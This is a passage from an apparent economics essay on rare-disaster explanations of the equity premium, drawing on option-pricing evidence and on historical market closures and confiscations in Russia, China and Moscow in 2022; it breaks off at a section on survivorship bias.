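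Barro also calculated how much of the premium a peso problem could explain. In his baseline with company debt, looking only at a period without disasters raises the premium by only about 0.4 percentage points. The rest compensates investors for bearing the risk, and they would still earn it on average over a long period with the expected number of disasters.

The model assumes that a bill is as likely to default in a small disaster as in a large one, which is a serious weakness. On Barro's list, defaults are more common in the large disasters. The 25 defaults are the wartime falls outside Latin America and Portugal, and they include all ten falls of 45 percent or more. If bills lost as much as stocks in those 25 events and kept their full value in the other 35, the formula would give a premium of 0.6 points at θ = 4, not 3.6.

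This calculation is crude, and bills in some occupied countries did much better than that, losing 2.2 percent a year in Denmark and 4.5 percent in Norway. Still, it suggests that the model explains a large premium of stocks over a truly safe asset, but explains much less well why stocks beat government bills, because bills failed in most of the disasters severe enough to matter.

Another criticism, from Equitable Growth's *Over at Grasping Reality* (2015), is that safe assets in Barro's model are in zero aggregate supply, meaning that whatever one person holds, somebody else owes. When everyone becomes afraid at once, they can't all move into safe assets, so only prices and interest rates can adjust. The post also rejects the model's implication that the high stock prices of 1929 and 2000 came from an unusually strong fear of catastrophe. That implication is hard to believe, and it repeats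 the odd result in the two-future example, where fear of a disaster made the stock more expensive.

### Consumption data and very large falls

Barro and José Ursúa later assembled better data, with long records of consumption for 24 countries and of GDP for 36, many going back to 1870. They lowered the threshold for a disaster to a 10 percent fall and found 95 disasters in consumption and 152 in GDP. Either measure gives a disaster probability of about 3.5 percent a year, an average fall of 21 or 22 percent and an average length of three and a half years. In wartime, consumption typically fell by more than GDP, as one would expect when armies take a growing share of output.

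With these data and a θ of 3.5, their model matched a premium of about 7 percentage points on the shares of companies with debt. It no longer did so when they left out the wars. This is roughly what we would expect from the older list, in which depressions contributed so little.

*Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (Barro and Ursúa, 2009) uses similar records to measure how often stock-market crashes and depressions coincide. In 25 countries, it counts 195 crashes, in which investors lost at least a quarter of their money after inflation, and 84 depressions of 10 percent or more. Most of the depressions, 58, coincided with a crash, and war played a part in 45 percent of these cases. This supports the assumption that stocks lose value when people are poor. However, about 70 percent of the crashes came without a depression, so stocks also lose value for many other reasons.

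The scarcity of very large falls remained a problem even with more data. In 2011 Barro and Tao Jin therefore fitted a smooth curve to the sizes of disasters instead of using the observed sizes directly. They measured each disaster by the ratio of consumption before it to consumption after it, so a halving counts as 2 and a fall of 75 percent as 4. The curve was a power law, in which the chance that a disaster exceeds some ratio z is proportional to z^(−α). With α at 4, close to their estimate, a disaster is one-sixteenth as likely to exceed 4 as to exceed 2.

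The weight in a disaster is z^θ, which grows with z while the probability shrinks. Averaging over the whole curve multiplies the weight at the smallest disaster by α/(α−θ). For α = 4, this factor is 4 when θ is 3, and 8 when θ is 3.5. At θ = 4 the average is infinite, because weight rises as fast as probability falls as disasters get larger. The sum over Barro's 60 falls was still finite at θ = 4, at 5.75 points, because a finite list has a largest entry. Barro and Jin concluded that a premium of 5 points implies a θ of about 3, with a range of 2 to 4.

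Their approach makes better use of the data, but it relies more on the shape of the curve in a region with hardly any observations. The premium then depends on falls of 80 or 90 percent, which none of these countries experienced in the period.

### Slow disasters and recoveries

In Barro's main model, a disaster happens in an instant and does permanent damage. Real disasters take years, during which the economy would otherwise have grown. When Barro measured each fall against its growth trend, the average rose from 29 to 35 percent and the premium (before company debt) from 3.6 to 6.4 points. But a slow disaster also spreads investors' losses over several years. When he made each period in the model three years long, the premium came down to 4.6 points, and with five-year periods it was 3.8, close to the original 3.6.

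Recoveries make a greater difference. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) built a statistical model in which disasters unfold over several years, may strike many countries together, and may be followed by a recovery. The carry-trade calculation used their estimate of 1.7 percent a year. The average disaster lasts six and a half years and cuts consumption by 30 percent, but consumption eventually regains about half of that loss.

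A share is a claim on all of a company's future dividends, so a temporary fall in output reduces its value less than a permanent one. If output drops by 30 percent and half of the loss is permanent, a patient owner loses closer to 15 percent. In the simple formula, halving the stock's loss without changing the weight would halve the premium. In the published version of the fuller model, the premium is still sizable, but substantially smaller than in models without recoveries.

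Slow disasters also make it harder to explain why stocks crash when a disaster begins. At that point, people expect to be poorer in the years ahead. If they strongly dislike uneven spending, they try to save, partly by buying stocks, which would push stock prices up. To get a crash instead, Nakamura and colleagues treat the dislike of uneven spending separately from risk aversion and assume it is weak. They then need a risk aversion of about 6.4, above the range most economists find plausible, to match the historical premium.

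## Stock index options and the tests of disaster models

Consumption records contain only the disasters that happened, but option prices can also reflect disasters that investors merely fear, because people buy some options mainly as protection against a crash. A stock index is an average of many share prices, such as the S&P 500 for large American companies. A put option on an index pays its owner only if the index is below a set level, called the strike, on a set date. The payment is the difference between the strike and the index.

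### Working out a crash from two prices

In the two-future economy, there was a 2 percent chance of a disaster and θ was 4. Suppose an index will stand at 100 next year without a disaster and at 70 after one. In the disaster, a put with a strike of 80 pays 10 and one with a strike of 75 pays 5. Their prices, measured in bills to leave out interest, are 0.78 and 0.39.

Suppose a trader sees these prices and knows only that the index will end either at 100 or somewhere below 75. She buys the 80 put and sells the 75 put. This costs her 0.39 and pays 5 if there is a crash, so the risk-neutral probability of a crash is 0.39/5, or 7.8 percent. At that probability, the 80 put, which costs 0.78, must pay 10 in a crash, so the index would end at 70. The two option prices give her both the probability and the size of the fall, whereas with only the stock price she needed to know the size before she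 could work out the probability.

A real index can end at any level, so one pair of strikes isn't enough. A trader can buy one put, sell another with a slightly lower strike, and use the net cost to work out the risk-neutral probability that the index ends below that level. Breeden and Litzenberger showed in 1978 that repeating this at every strike gives the whole distribution.

The actual probability in the example is still 2 percent. The 80 put pays 0.20 on average, about a quarter of its price. Buyers accept this, as they do with other insurance, because the put pays when money is worth about four times as much to them. The trader also needs either a record of past returns or an assumption about θ to get from 7.8 percent back to 2 percent.

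Traders usually quote an option's price as an implied volatility, the standard deviation of stock returns that would justify the price if returns followed a bell curve. If they did, implied volatility would be the same at every strike. Seo and Wachter (2016), in *Option prices in a model with stochastic disaster risk*, show that implied volatilities on three-month S&P 500 puts between 1996 and 2012 were higher than the 16 percent standard deviation of actual stock prices, and were highest at low strikes. Puts that pay only after a large fall were therefore especially expensive, as we would expect if investors fear a disaster.

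### Smaller disasters than in the consumption records

Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters implied by equity index options*, checked whether the disasters implied by option prices resemble those in international consumption data. The two are hard to compare because consumption records give actual probabilities of falls in consumption, while options give risk-neutral probabilities of falls in stock prices. To connect them, Backus and colleagues assumed that stock returns move with consumption growth, but by about 4.3 times as much, and that a single θ describes all investors.

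For the consumption model, they assumed a 1 percent yearly chance of a sudden fall of about a quarter, and chose θ to match an equity premium of 4.4 points. For the options model, they used estimates by Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2007), based on S&P 500 options from 1987 to 2003, and worked backward to the consumption growth that would justify the prices. Backus and colleagues report these results:

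| | From consumption records | From option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Typical size | fall of 26% | fall of 0.6% |
| Risk aversion θ needed | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Yearly chance of a fall of 3 standard deviations or more | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Yearly chance of a fall of 5 standard deviations or more | 0.79% | 0.02% |

The two models give about the same probability for a year in which consumption falls about 8 percent, or three standard deviations below average, but their probabilities differ for much larger falls. A fall of about 14 percent, or five standard deviations below average, happens once in 127 years in the consumption model and once in 5,000 years in the options model. Because milder disasters justify a smaller premium, θ must be nearly twice as high in the options model to produce the same premium.

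They also did the reverse calculation, using the consumption model to work out what options would cost. The model priced puts with strikes near the current index too low, and puts with low strikes too high relative to them.

The paper concludes that options imply smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes than the international records do, but they still imply disaster risk. The yearly chance of a fall of three standard deviations is 0.13 percent under a bell curve and more than six times that in the options model. Option prices also suggest that investors dislike crashes more than the simple formula allows. In a 2009 draft, Backus and colleagues calculated that the prices imply a risk aversion of 14 when stocks lose 10 percent and 3.5 when they gain 10 percent, so no single θ fits both.

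The evidence is weakest for the largest disasters. The plotted options have strikes within about 6 percent of the current index. A put with a strike 6 percent below the index pays after a 10 percent fall and after a 60 percent fall, so its price cannot clearly separate frequent small crashes from rare enormous ones. The figure of once in 5,000 years must therefore depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

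### How likely is the observed history?

*Can rare events explain the equity premium puzzle?* (Julliard and Ghosh, 2012) concludes that they probably cannot. The American record may contain too few disasters, and ordinary estimates of θ would miss this because they count every year equally. Julliard and Ghosh instead let the probability of each year vary, and looked for the probabilities closest to the actual record that would make stocks fairly priced. For 1929 to 2009, their estimate of θ was still 28.5, and a statistical test rejected a value as low as 10.

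They then considered whether the United States had been lucky to have only the Depression. They replaced the Depression with each of 58 disasters from Barro and Ursúa's records, one at a time. Every resulting estimate of θ was at least 10, and the median was about 41.

They also added all 58 disasters to the American record and varied how often one began. Explaining the premium required a disaster to begin every 10.4 years with θ at 10, or every 6.6 years with θ at 4. But when they compressed each disaster into a single year, as Barro's main model does, a θ of about 4 was enough with a disaster every 59 years. The disagreement with Barro is therefore mostly about how quickly the losses occur.

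Tsai and Wachter give a simple example of why this matters so much. With θ at 10.5, a 1 percent yearly chance of a sudden 25 percent fall produces a premium of 4.8 points. If the same loss is spread over four years, as a 4 percent yearly chance of a 7 percent fall, the premium is only 0.31 points. The sudden fall makes money about 20 times as valuable, while the smaller one only about doubles its value. (Barro's longer periods kept most of a disaster inside one period, so his premium fell much less.)

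One reply is that the simple formula leaves out the effect of news, because the value of money in it depends only on how much people consume now. Suppose people also care about when they learn about their future, and one bad year makes another more likely. Then the first year of a depression is very bad news, and both stock prices and investors' sense of how well off they are fall at once. Tsai and Wachter find that the premium is then about as large as if the whole loss had come in one year. The reply works, but the model loses the simplicity that made Barro's explanation attractive.

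Julliard and Ghosh also estimated how likely the puzzle would be if disasters explained it. They set θ at 10 and found the smallest change in the probabilities of different years that would eliminate the puzzle. The change raised the probability of a year with a stock-market crash from 21 to 28 percent. With these new probabilities, they generated 10,000 artificial histories as long as the real one. In the real history, 5.9 percentage points of the yearly premium were unexplained, but only about 2 percent of the artificial histories had an unexplained premium that large. They conclude that anyone who believes the disaster explanation should also believe that the puzzle itself is a rare event.

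I'd be cautious about this result, because every artificial year is a copy of a real American year. No year can be worse than the worst on record, so bad years have to be common to explain the puzzle. In Barro's model they are rarer and much deeper. At his probability of 1.7 percent, about a quarter of all 81-year histories would have no disaster, and the puzzle would usually appear in those, although the real history did include the Depression. The test is therefore stronger evidence against explanations based on bad luck with familiar events than against those based on fear of something unprecedented.

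Disaster risk also made it harder to explain why some stocks earn more than others. For ten groups of American stocks, sorted by recent performance, differences in consumption risk accounted for 79 percent of the differences in average returns, but only 0.1 percent with the disaster probabilities. Nearly all stocks fall together in a crash, so giving crashes more weight makes stocks look more alike.

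### When the risk of disaster changes

The stock market in the model that Backus and colleagues tested is also not volatile enough. If the chance of disaster never changes, stock prices move only when dividends do. Outside disasters, the model's market would be much calmer than the real one, where returns have a standard deviation of 16 percent a year even though consumption varies by less than 2 percent.

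Two later models let disaster risk change over time. In *Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix 2012), what changes is how badly each asset would do in a disaster, while in Wachter (2013) it is the probability of a disaster. In both models, stock prices can fall because investors become more afraid of a disaster, even if none follows.

As in the simple model, a higher probability of disaster makes people want to save more, which pushes stock prices up. The higher premium they demand and the lower dividends they expect push prices down. Suppose a disaster would cut consumption by 30 percent and dividends by half, θ is 4, and stocks currently sell for 20 times their yearly dividends. If the risks are constant,

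price ÷ dividend = 1 ÷ (bill return + equity premium − expected dividend growth),

so a multiple of 20 means that the sum in brackets is 5 percent. The table shows what happens if the yearly chance of disaster rises permanently from 2 to 3 percent.

| | θ also governs saving | Separate number for saving, as in Wachter's model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in bill return, points | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Change in equity premium, points | +1.6 | +1.6 |
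| Change in expected dividend growth, points | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| New price as a multiple of dividends | 25.5 | 17.1 |

In the middle column, fear of disaster raises stock prices, the same odd result as in Barro's model. In the last column, people dislike risk just as much but are more willing to let their spending vary from year to year. Bill returns then fall less, and stocks lose about 14 percent of their value. In Wachter's model, a given change in the probability of disaster moves prices less, because the probability tends to drift back to its average.

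Seo and Wachter used this model to answer Backus and colleagues. They kept the parameters from Wachter's 2013 paper, which she had chosen without looking at option prices, and took disaster sizes from Barro and Ursúa. With a constant probability of disaster, the model again overpriced low-strike puts relative to other puts, but it came much closer to the pattern in actual prices when they let the probability vary.

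This happens because swings in the fear of disaster cause moderate falls in the stock market even in calm years. Puts with strikes near the current index often pay out after such falls, so they become more valuable. Investors also dislike an increase in disaster risk in its own right, and will pay extra for something that gains value when that risk rises. Option prices can then be consistent with disasters as large as those in the consumption records. However, the probability of disaster is still the only quantity that changes in the model, and the gap between low-strike and high-strike puts varies less in the model than in reality.

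Economists can use the same reasoning to infer the probability of disaster from stock prices. In a summary for the NBER, Wachter does this with the S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio. The implied probability was high and unstable from 1910 to 1945, peaking at 14 percent. It was moderately high in the 1970s and early 1980s, then fell until the financial crisis of 2008.

### Can anyone measure the probability?

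An unseen probability that can change at any time could explain almost any movement in stock prices. One way to constrain it is to measure people's beliefs separately. Naebi (2026) used forecasters' estimates of the chance of very low economic growth, taken from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, as the probability of disaster in models by Barro, Gourio and Gabaix. The predicted equity premium rose in crises but was too low in normal times. It averaged about 3.3 percentage points, roughly half the historical American premium.

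Naebi describes this as a conservative upper-bound test, presumably because the survey's worst outcomes include recessions much milder than Barro's disasters. If so, the result weakens the claim that disasters explain the whole premium, although half the premium is still far more than Mehra and Prescott's original model could produce. Forecasters may also worry more or less about a collapse than investors do.

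Gerrit Meyerheim's working paper, *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, keeps Barro's probability but changes the weight on disasters. According to *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)*, a summary on 190researchblog, the actual yearly chance of disaster in the model is about 1.7 percent, but the risk-neutral probability is about 13 percent. In a disaster, consumption falls by 29 percent and stocks lose 44 percent. Multiplying the difference between the two probabilities by the loss on stocks gives a premium of about 5 percentage points, most of the 5.8 points the model is meant to match.

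In the simple formula, a risk-neutral probability of 13 percent would require a θ of about 6.3. Meyerheim instead keeps θ at an ordinary value and adds a separate tendency to overweight bad outcomes, which he calls tail aversion. According to the summary, telling this model apart from the standard one could take about 40 years of annual data.

That makes it vulnerable to an objection by Chen, Dou and Kogan, in *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models* (2024). Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity because they can't see it. Similarly, an economist may infer the probability of disaster from the stock prices that it is supposed to explain, while consumption data contain very little information about it. Chen, Dou and Kogan measure how much a model relies on such hidden information, and rare disasters are one of their examples. They argue that models that rely on it heavily are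 hard to refute and likely to fit new data badly.

The premium formula shows how serious this is. With θ at 4, all of these disasters produce a premium of 5 points:

| Fall in consumption | Yearly chance needed | Chance of 100 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 51% |
| 60% | 0.22% | 80% |

By the usual statistical standard, a calm century would rule out only the first row. The premium is the same for all the others, so it can't help us choose among them.

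Researchers could use the prices of index puts at several low strikes to separate the size of a disaster from its risk-neutral probability. For example, a put with a strike of 50 on an index now at 100 would cost more if investors feared a 60 percent fall than if they feared a 40 percent fall. But these prices still wouldn't let researchers separate the actual probability from the weight.

The best defence of these models is that one set of beliefs has to fit several markets at once. Seo and Wachter did not choose their parameters to fit option prices, so their model could easily have failed to match them. The NBER summary describes another test, which uses insurance against defaults by large, financially strong companies. The safest slice of this market would lose money only if about 40 percent of the companies defaulted. Insuring it cost almost nothing before 2007, but by early 2008 investors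 were paying close to $1 per $100 insured. A disaster model fitted to option prices also explained these costs. These results are evidence for the models, though they support the risk-neutral probabilities more directly than the actual ones.

### What a put option needs in order to pay

All of these estimates assume that the owner of a put can collect, which requires an open exchange. If the exchange closes, there may be no index level for settling the contract and nobody to buy it.

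The seller of an option must also be able to pay. On exchanges, a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and demands collateral, so the failure of one seller need not hurt the buyer. This protection is weaker if a crash ruins many sellers at once. Insurance against the default of 40 percent of large companies is an extreme case, because its seller would have to survive the same collapse to pay the buyer.

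Finally, an index put protects investors only if money keeps enough of its value. The put covers a fall in stock prices measured in currency, but investors care about what their shares will buy. During Germany's hyperinflation, share prices in marks rose even as shares lost much of their real value, so a put with a fixed strike in marks would have paid nothing.

If buyers expect these failures, they pay less for puts. In the example with two strikes, suppose puts pay in only half of all disasters, and those disasters are no milder than the rest. The 80 put then costs 0.39 instead of 0.78, and the trader calculates a risk-neutral probability of 3.9 percent, even though disasters are as likely and as painful as before.

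The worst falls on Barro's list came from the Second World War, and an investor who feared another war like that would have little reason to pay extra for a put. This may be one reason why Backus and colleagues found that option prices implied smaller disasters than those in the consumption records.

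## Stock markets that closed in Russia and China

When an exchange closes, investors can't sell their shares there, but they still own them. Almost every stock exchange in the world closed at the start of the First World War and reopened within the next four years, according to Global Financial Data's *Stock Market Closures*. Paris and London were trading again by January 1915, as Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz report in *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* (2008), although Paris at first readmitted only 50 of its 1,330 securities. While an exchange was closed, an owner who needed cash had to find a private buyer and perhaps accept a poor price. In Russia, and later in China, shareholders lost their ownership of the companies as well as the market for their shares.

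### St Petersburg, 1865 to 1917

Goetzmann and Huang (2015), in *Momentum in Imperial Russia*, collected monthly share prices for the St Petersburg exchange from January 1865 to July 1914. The number of firms averaged 64 and peaked at 206 in April 1912. Many were listed for only part of this time, and Investment Office's *Russia Indices 1913* counts about 425 different companies over the exchange's last 52 years. The shareholders were mostly members of the ruling elite, company insiders and wealthy merchants, though small speculators joined them after an 1893 law allowed trading for future delivery.

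Goetzmann and Huang's index of the Russian market returned 5.78 percent a year for half a century, almost the same as the 5.82 percent they calculate for New York over the same period. At that rate, a rouble invested in 1865 would have grown to about 16 by the summer of 1914.

The exchange closed that July, reopened for two months in 1917, and then closed again for 74 years. The Bolsheviks nationalised the banks in December 1917 and large-scale industry the following June. Goetzmann and Huang put the loss to long-term shareholders at 100 percent, which wiped out the earlier gains as well. (This may be slightly too harsh. The empire had included Poland and the Baltic states, and some companies there ended up outside Soviet territory.)

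Share prices gave little sign of the loss beforehand. If investors had seen a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, they should have earned about 2 percentage points a year more before the loss than in a similar market without that risk. Russian shares earned no more than American ones, though the comparison is rough because the two indices are in different currencies and the Russian dividend records are incomplete. Russian returns fell to 1.85 percent a year in the 1900s, the decade of the war with Japan and the 1905 revolution, so investors may have become more worried by then.

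### A cancelled bond that kept its price

Russia's foreign debt is better evidence, because it kept trading abroad after the revolution. On 8 February 1918, the Soviet government published a decree repudiating every bond issued under the Tsars. French investors held 40 to 45 percent of Russia's government debt. Russian securities made up about 4.5 percent of all private wealth in France, and 1.6 million people there later registered claims.

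*Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) tracks the Paris price of a 5 percent Russian bond issued in 1906. The day after the Soviet decree repudiating the debt, the bond sold for 55 percent of its face value. It never fell below 45 percent over the next two years, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5 percent.

Some of the fall had come earlier. When rumours of a draft decree spread in mid-January, the price dropped from 56 to 50.75 in a few days, and it did not move on the day of the decree. Bernal and colleagues studied a similar bond from 1909. It averaged about 72 percent of face value in Paris between January 1916 and the repudiation, so investors had already seen some risk of default. Between the repudiation and August 1919 it averaged about 48 percent, still two-thirds of its earlier average.

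If we ignore delays and missed interest, a price of 48 could mean either a 48 percent risk-neutral probability of full repayment or certain repayment of 48 percent of what was owed. We can't tell which from the price alone, but buyers at that price did not believe the bonds were worthless.

### Four possible payers

Bernal and colleagues list four ways in which French holders could reasonably have hoped to get some money back.

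1. *The Soviets might change their minds.* They offered several times to discuss the debt as part of peace negotiations. The 1906 bond gained 9 percent in a week when they first proposed talks in December 1918, but later offers had almost no effect, presumably because no money followed.

2. *The Bolsheviks might lose the civil war.* Their main opponents, the White armies, promised to honour the debt. The bond rose 8.7 percent in one day on rumours of a counter-revolution in April 1918, and about 8 percent in October 1919 when White troops advanced to Orel, on the way to Moscow. That same month, a British-American consortium lent $40 million to the White government in Omsk, secured by gold in Hong Kong. The Bolsheviks took Omsk three weeks later.

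3. *New countries might take over part of the debt.* The Treaty of Berlin had set a precedent in 1878, when it assigned part of the Ottoman debt to Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro. In September 1918, a short-lived Ukrainian government promised an advance on interest for bonds held in its banks, but foreign bondholders never received anything.

4. *France might pay.* The French government had encouraged its citizens to lend to Russia. In the 1860s, it had repaid about half of what French investors lost when Mexico repudiated its bonds. In September 1918, it let holders use some of their unpaid Russian interest coupons to buy up to half of their subscription to a new French war loan.

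Oosterlinck and Ureche-Rangau (2008), in *Multiple Potential Payers and Sovereign Bond Prices*, found that having several possible payers made the bond more valuable and its price less volatile. To see why, suppose each of the four had a 15 percent chance of paying in full, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would pay is 1 − 0.85^4, or 48 percent, which happens to match the average Paris price of the 1909 bond. If no more than one of them could pay, the chance would be 60 percent, and if they would all pay in the same circumstances, it would be 15 percent. In reality, the chances were linked. For example, a Soviet promise to pay gave France less reason to do so.

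Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, describe the bond's high price as a peso problem. In the original peso problem, lenders in Mexico before 1976 feared a loss that had not yet happened. The French bondholders were instead hoping for a rescue, which never came.

The link between prices and particular events is weaker than the dates suggest. News from Russia took days or weeks to reach Paris, and there was so much of it that a historian can find an event to match almost any price change. The 1906 bond rose sharply after the murder of the Tsar, and it fell 5 percent on the day a White army captured Perm. Oosterlinck admits that some of these results remain unexplained.

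The market was also very thin at times. In December 1917, a French financial paper called it non-existent because sellers could not find buyers, and trading almost stopped again in early 1919. A few small trades at 55 percent of face value don't show that 1.6 million people could have sold at that price.

### The same bond in Paris and London

The 1909 bond also traded in London. Wartime rules stopped traders from buying it in one city and selling it in the other between January 1916 and August 1919, so the two prices could drift apart. Bernal and colleagues compared them:

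| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Average price before the repudiation, % of face value | 72.45 | 72.56 |
| Average price after the repudiation, % of face value | 47.73 | 44.80 |

The gap appeared only after the repudiation, when the correlation between daily returns in the two cities also dropped from 0.56 to 0.12. They attribute the gap to hopes of a rescue by the French government, since British investors had little reason to expect one from their own. If differences in trading volume or access to news had caused the gap, it should have appeared before 1918 as well.

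This seems right, but it also suggests that rescue hopes explain only a small part of the price. If France had been expected to repay half, as it had after the Mexican repudiation, a gap of 2.93 points would require only a 6 percent chance of a rescue in cases where nobody else paid. The remaining 45 points were there in London too. Oosterlinck had earlier suggested that the hope of a French takeover was probably the main reason the bonds stayed so valuable, and the London price counts against this. (Britain did exchange some short-term Russian debt for its own bonds in 1918, so hopes in London may not have been zero.)

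Bernal and colleagues also conclude that news about Russia itself became secondary in Paris, because local shocks explained about 98 percent of the variation in returns there. But local shocks explained 97 percent in London, where Bernal and colleagues assume that nobody expected a rescue. Thin trading and slow news could also have weakened the link between the two cities.

What holders eventually received depended even more on their nationality. Japan's government bought the bonds its citizens held, so they lost nothing. Italy exchanged Russian bonds for its own at about half of face value. The Soviets agreed to pay German holders in gold as part of their peace settlement with Germany.

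### The settlement of 1997

French holders had to wait until the 1990s for a settlement. Russia paid France $400 million under agreements signed in 1996 and 1997 to settle all claims between the two countries from before May 1945. According to an official report published by Vie publique, France had to divide the money among the claimants and would add only interest.

The settlement covered confiscated property as well as bonds. According to a French government answer to Massat, in *Question écrite n° 25015*, 315,219 bondholders with about 9 million bonds were paid. Even if they had received the whole sum, they would have got about $44 a bond. One deputy, Retailleau, in *Question écrite n° 47216*, put the settlement at less than 1 percent of what French families had lent. Another, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, expected 350 to 400 francs for each bond, or 4 to 5 percent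 of the 8,500 that holders claimed. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how the original debt is valued.

Bondholders lost more from the delay than from the size of the payment. Discounted at 5 percent a year, full repayment of the face value in 1997 would have been worth only 2 percent of that value in 1918. An investor who sold at 48 in Paris recovered most of the earlier price, while a buyer at 48 who kept the bond lost nearly everything. For most holders, then, the recovery that mattered was the price at which they could sell the bond in 1918 or 1919.

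Raoult's *Question écrite n° 50397* asked about the bonds in 2009, and the French government replied that the settlement was complete and final and that France would no longer support private claims. Holders still own their bonds, but they have no government to press for payment on their behalf. According to another answer published by the Assemblée nationale, Britain had been in a stronger position because it could compensate its citizens from Russian assets deposited there.

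### Shanghai, 1941 to 1949

By the 1930s, Shanghai was one of the main financial centres in Asia, with a stock exchange run by foreigners as well as a Chinese one. Foreign investors could trade shares in banks, utilities and rubber plantations, many of them issued by companies registered in Hong Kong. On 8 December 1941, Japanese troops occupied the International Settlement, the foreign-run part of the city, and trading on the foreign-run exchange stopped.

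Shanghai's stock exchange reopened in 1946 but lasted only until the Communist victory in 1949, and the city did not have another until 1990. Share prices from the last years before it closed are a poor guide to what investors feared, because hyperinflation distorted them, as it had in Germany.

China's new Communist government took over private business more gradually than the Bolsheviks had. By 1956, most of the remaining private firms had become joint ventures with the state. The state in effect turned the former owners' shares into a bond on terms it chose, paying 5 percent a year on the shares' official value until it stopped in 1966.

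Foreign owners did better if their company had assets outside China. The Hongkong and Shanghai Bank lost most of its mainland business, but its shares survived because its head office and much of its business were in Hong Kong. In 1979, China agreed to pay Americans $80.5 million for certified property losses of about $197 million. That is 41 cents on the dollar, or about 9 cents when discounted to 1949 at 5 percent a year. The United States had kept Chinese assets frozen since the Korean War, which gave China a reason to settle.

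### Moscow in 2022

Russian stocks lost more than a quarter of their value between October 2021 and the eve of the invasion of Ukraine, then fell by another third on 24 February 2022, the day it began. Investors had therefore priced in some risk of war, but much less than what followed. The Moscow Exchange held its last normal session on 25 February and then stopped trading shares for almost a month.

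The Moscow Exchange reopened on 24 March 2022 with 33 stocks, which Russian residents could trade but most foreigners could not sell. By then, the index providers MSCI and FTSE Russell had removed Russian shares from their main international indices at a price of zero or close to it. An index fund has to be able to buy and sell what is in its index, so a share it can't sell is worth very little to it. The price did not mean that the companies were worthless or that foreigners had legally lost their shares.

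Receipts for shares in Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, traded in London, each standing for four ordinary shares. The price of a receipt fell to about one cent in early March. When trading resumed in Moscow three weeks later, four ordinary shares cost more than 500 roubles. As in 1918, the price depended on who owned the claim and where, but this time the owners inside Russia were better off.

Foreign lenders also had trouble collecting. In June 2022, Russia missed the deadline to deliver about $100 million in interest on two foreign-currency bonds (Wall Street Journal 2022). Sanctions had cut Russia off from most of the international payments system, so the missed payments did not show that it had run out of money. The bonds had traded at a small fraction of their face value since shortly after the invasion.

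### A market with a 3 percent weight

Russian stocks made up about 3 percent of MSCI's emerging-markets index before the invasion. Suppose a foreign investor has 3 percent of her wealth in a market like this, and the market goes to zero. If the other 97 percent earns 5 percent a year, she recovers the loss in less than eight months.

The pricing rule gives the price she would pay for shares in this market before any closure. Suppose θ is 4 and the market has a 2 percent chance each year of closing for good. A closure would reduce her wealth from 1 to 0.97, so the weight on that future is 0.97^(−4), or 1.13. A share that pays 1 if the market survives and nothing if it closes is worth 0.977 safe bills to her. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would pay 0.980.

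An investor who lives in the country usually has much more to lose. The table compares owners who have different shares of their wealth in the market, assuming that they keep the rest somewhere safe:

| Share of wealth in the market | Weight if it closes | Risk-neutral probability of closing | Value of a share, in bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.13 | 2.3% | 0.977 |
| 25% | 3.16 | 6.1% | 0.939 |
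| 50% | 16 | 24.6% | 0.754 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 99.5% | 0.005 |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the simple formula gives extreme results when people lose almost everything. But the differences in value explain why locals and foreigners trade. Someone with half her wealth in the market would sell a share for 0.90, and the foreigner would buy it. If they can trade freely, the price ends up closer to the foreigner's value.

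Prices can therefore reflect little fear even when people in the country are terrified. In years without a closure, the foreign investor earns about 2.3 percentage points more on stocks than on bills. About 2 of those points cover the average loss from closures, and only 0.3 compensates her for the risk. Prices would reflect more of the local fear in a stock market that foreigners couldn't enter.

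The same reasoning explains why claims keep some value after the loss. Suppose the market has closed and there is a 10 percent chance that owners will eventually get everything back. A claim with a face value of 100 is worth about 9 to the foreigner, because a recovery would barely change how rich she is. It is worth only 0.7 to the owner who has lost half her wealth, because it pays only if her wealth is restored, when she would need the money less. She is better off selling, and can do so as long as someone abroad has money to spend and the legal system there recognises the sale.

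French investors as a group were in a position like the foreigner's, with about 4.5 percent of their wealth in Russian securities. But some families had put most of their savings into Russian bonds, and the repudiation was a disaster for them.

### If the loss reaches every country

All the recoveries in these cases depended on people or assets outside the country. The Omsk lenders held gold in Hong Kong as security, the United States had frozen Chinese assets, and the French bondholders could sell in Paris. A confiscation that reached every country would leave nobody to buy the claims and no government to press for repayment.

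The more wealth a confiscation would take, the more investors would pay beforehand for property that is safe from it, as long as such property exists. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance this year of a confiscation that affects several countries at once, and a claim held in a country it doesn't reach pays 1 if it happens. With θ at 4, the claim is worth about 0.011 if investors lose 3 percent of their wealth, 0.042 if they lose 30 percent and 0.39 if they lose 60 percent. But if the confiscation reaches everyone, the claim can't pay, so it is worth nothing.

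Prices could therefore give a very strong warning of a loss that was more than local but less than universal, for example through a rush into the few places that still seemed safe. That signal would disappear if the loss were universal, as in an AI takeover that ended human property rights. In Barro's model, a 1 percent chance that all owners lose everything has the same effect on prices as a 2 percent chance that they all lose half, as long as the loss isn't tied to a fall in output. Neither would change the gap between the returns on stocks and bills.

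Investors don't know in advance which places will be safe. Moving money from Shanghai to Hong Kong in 1948 would have saved it, but an investor who did so in the autumn of 1941 would have found Hong Kong under Japanese occupation by the end of December.

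## The United States and survivorship bias in stock returns

Nobody in 1900 knew that New York's stock market would last and St Petersburg's would not. Economists usually measure stock returns in New York because its record is long, complete and easy to find. The record is long and complete partly because the market did well, so its average return may be higher than investors could reasonably have expected.

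### A market that drops out of the record

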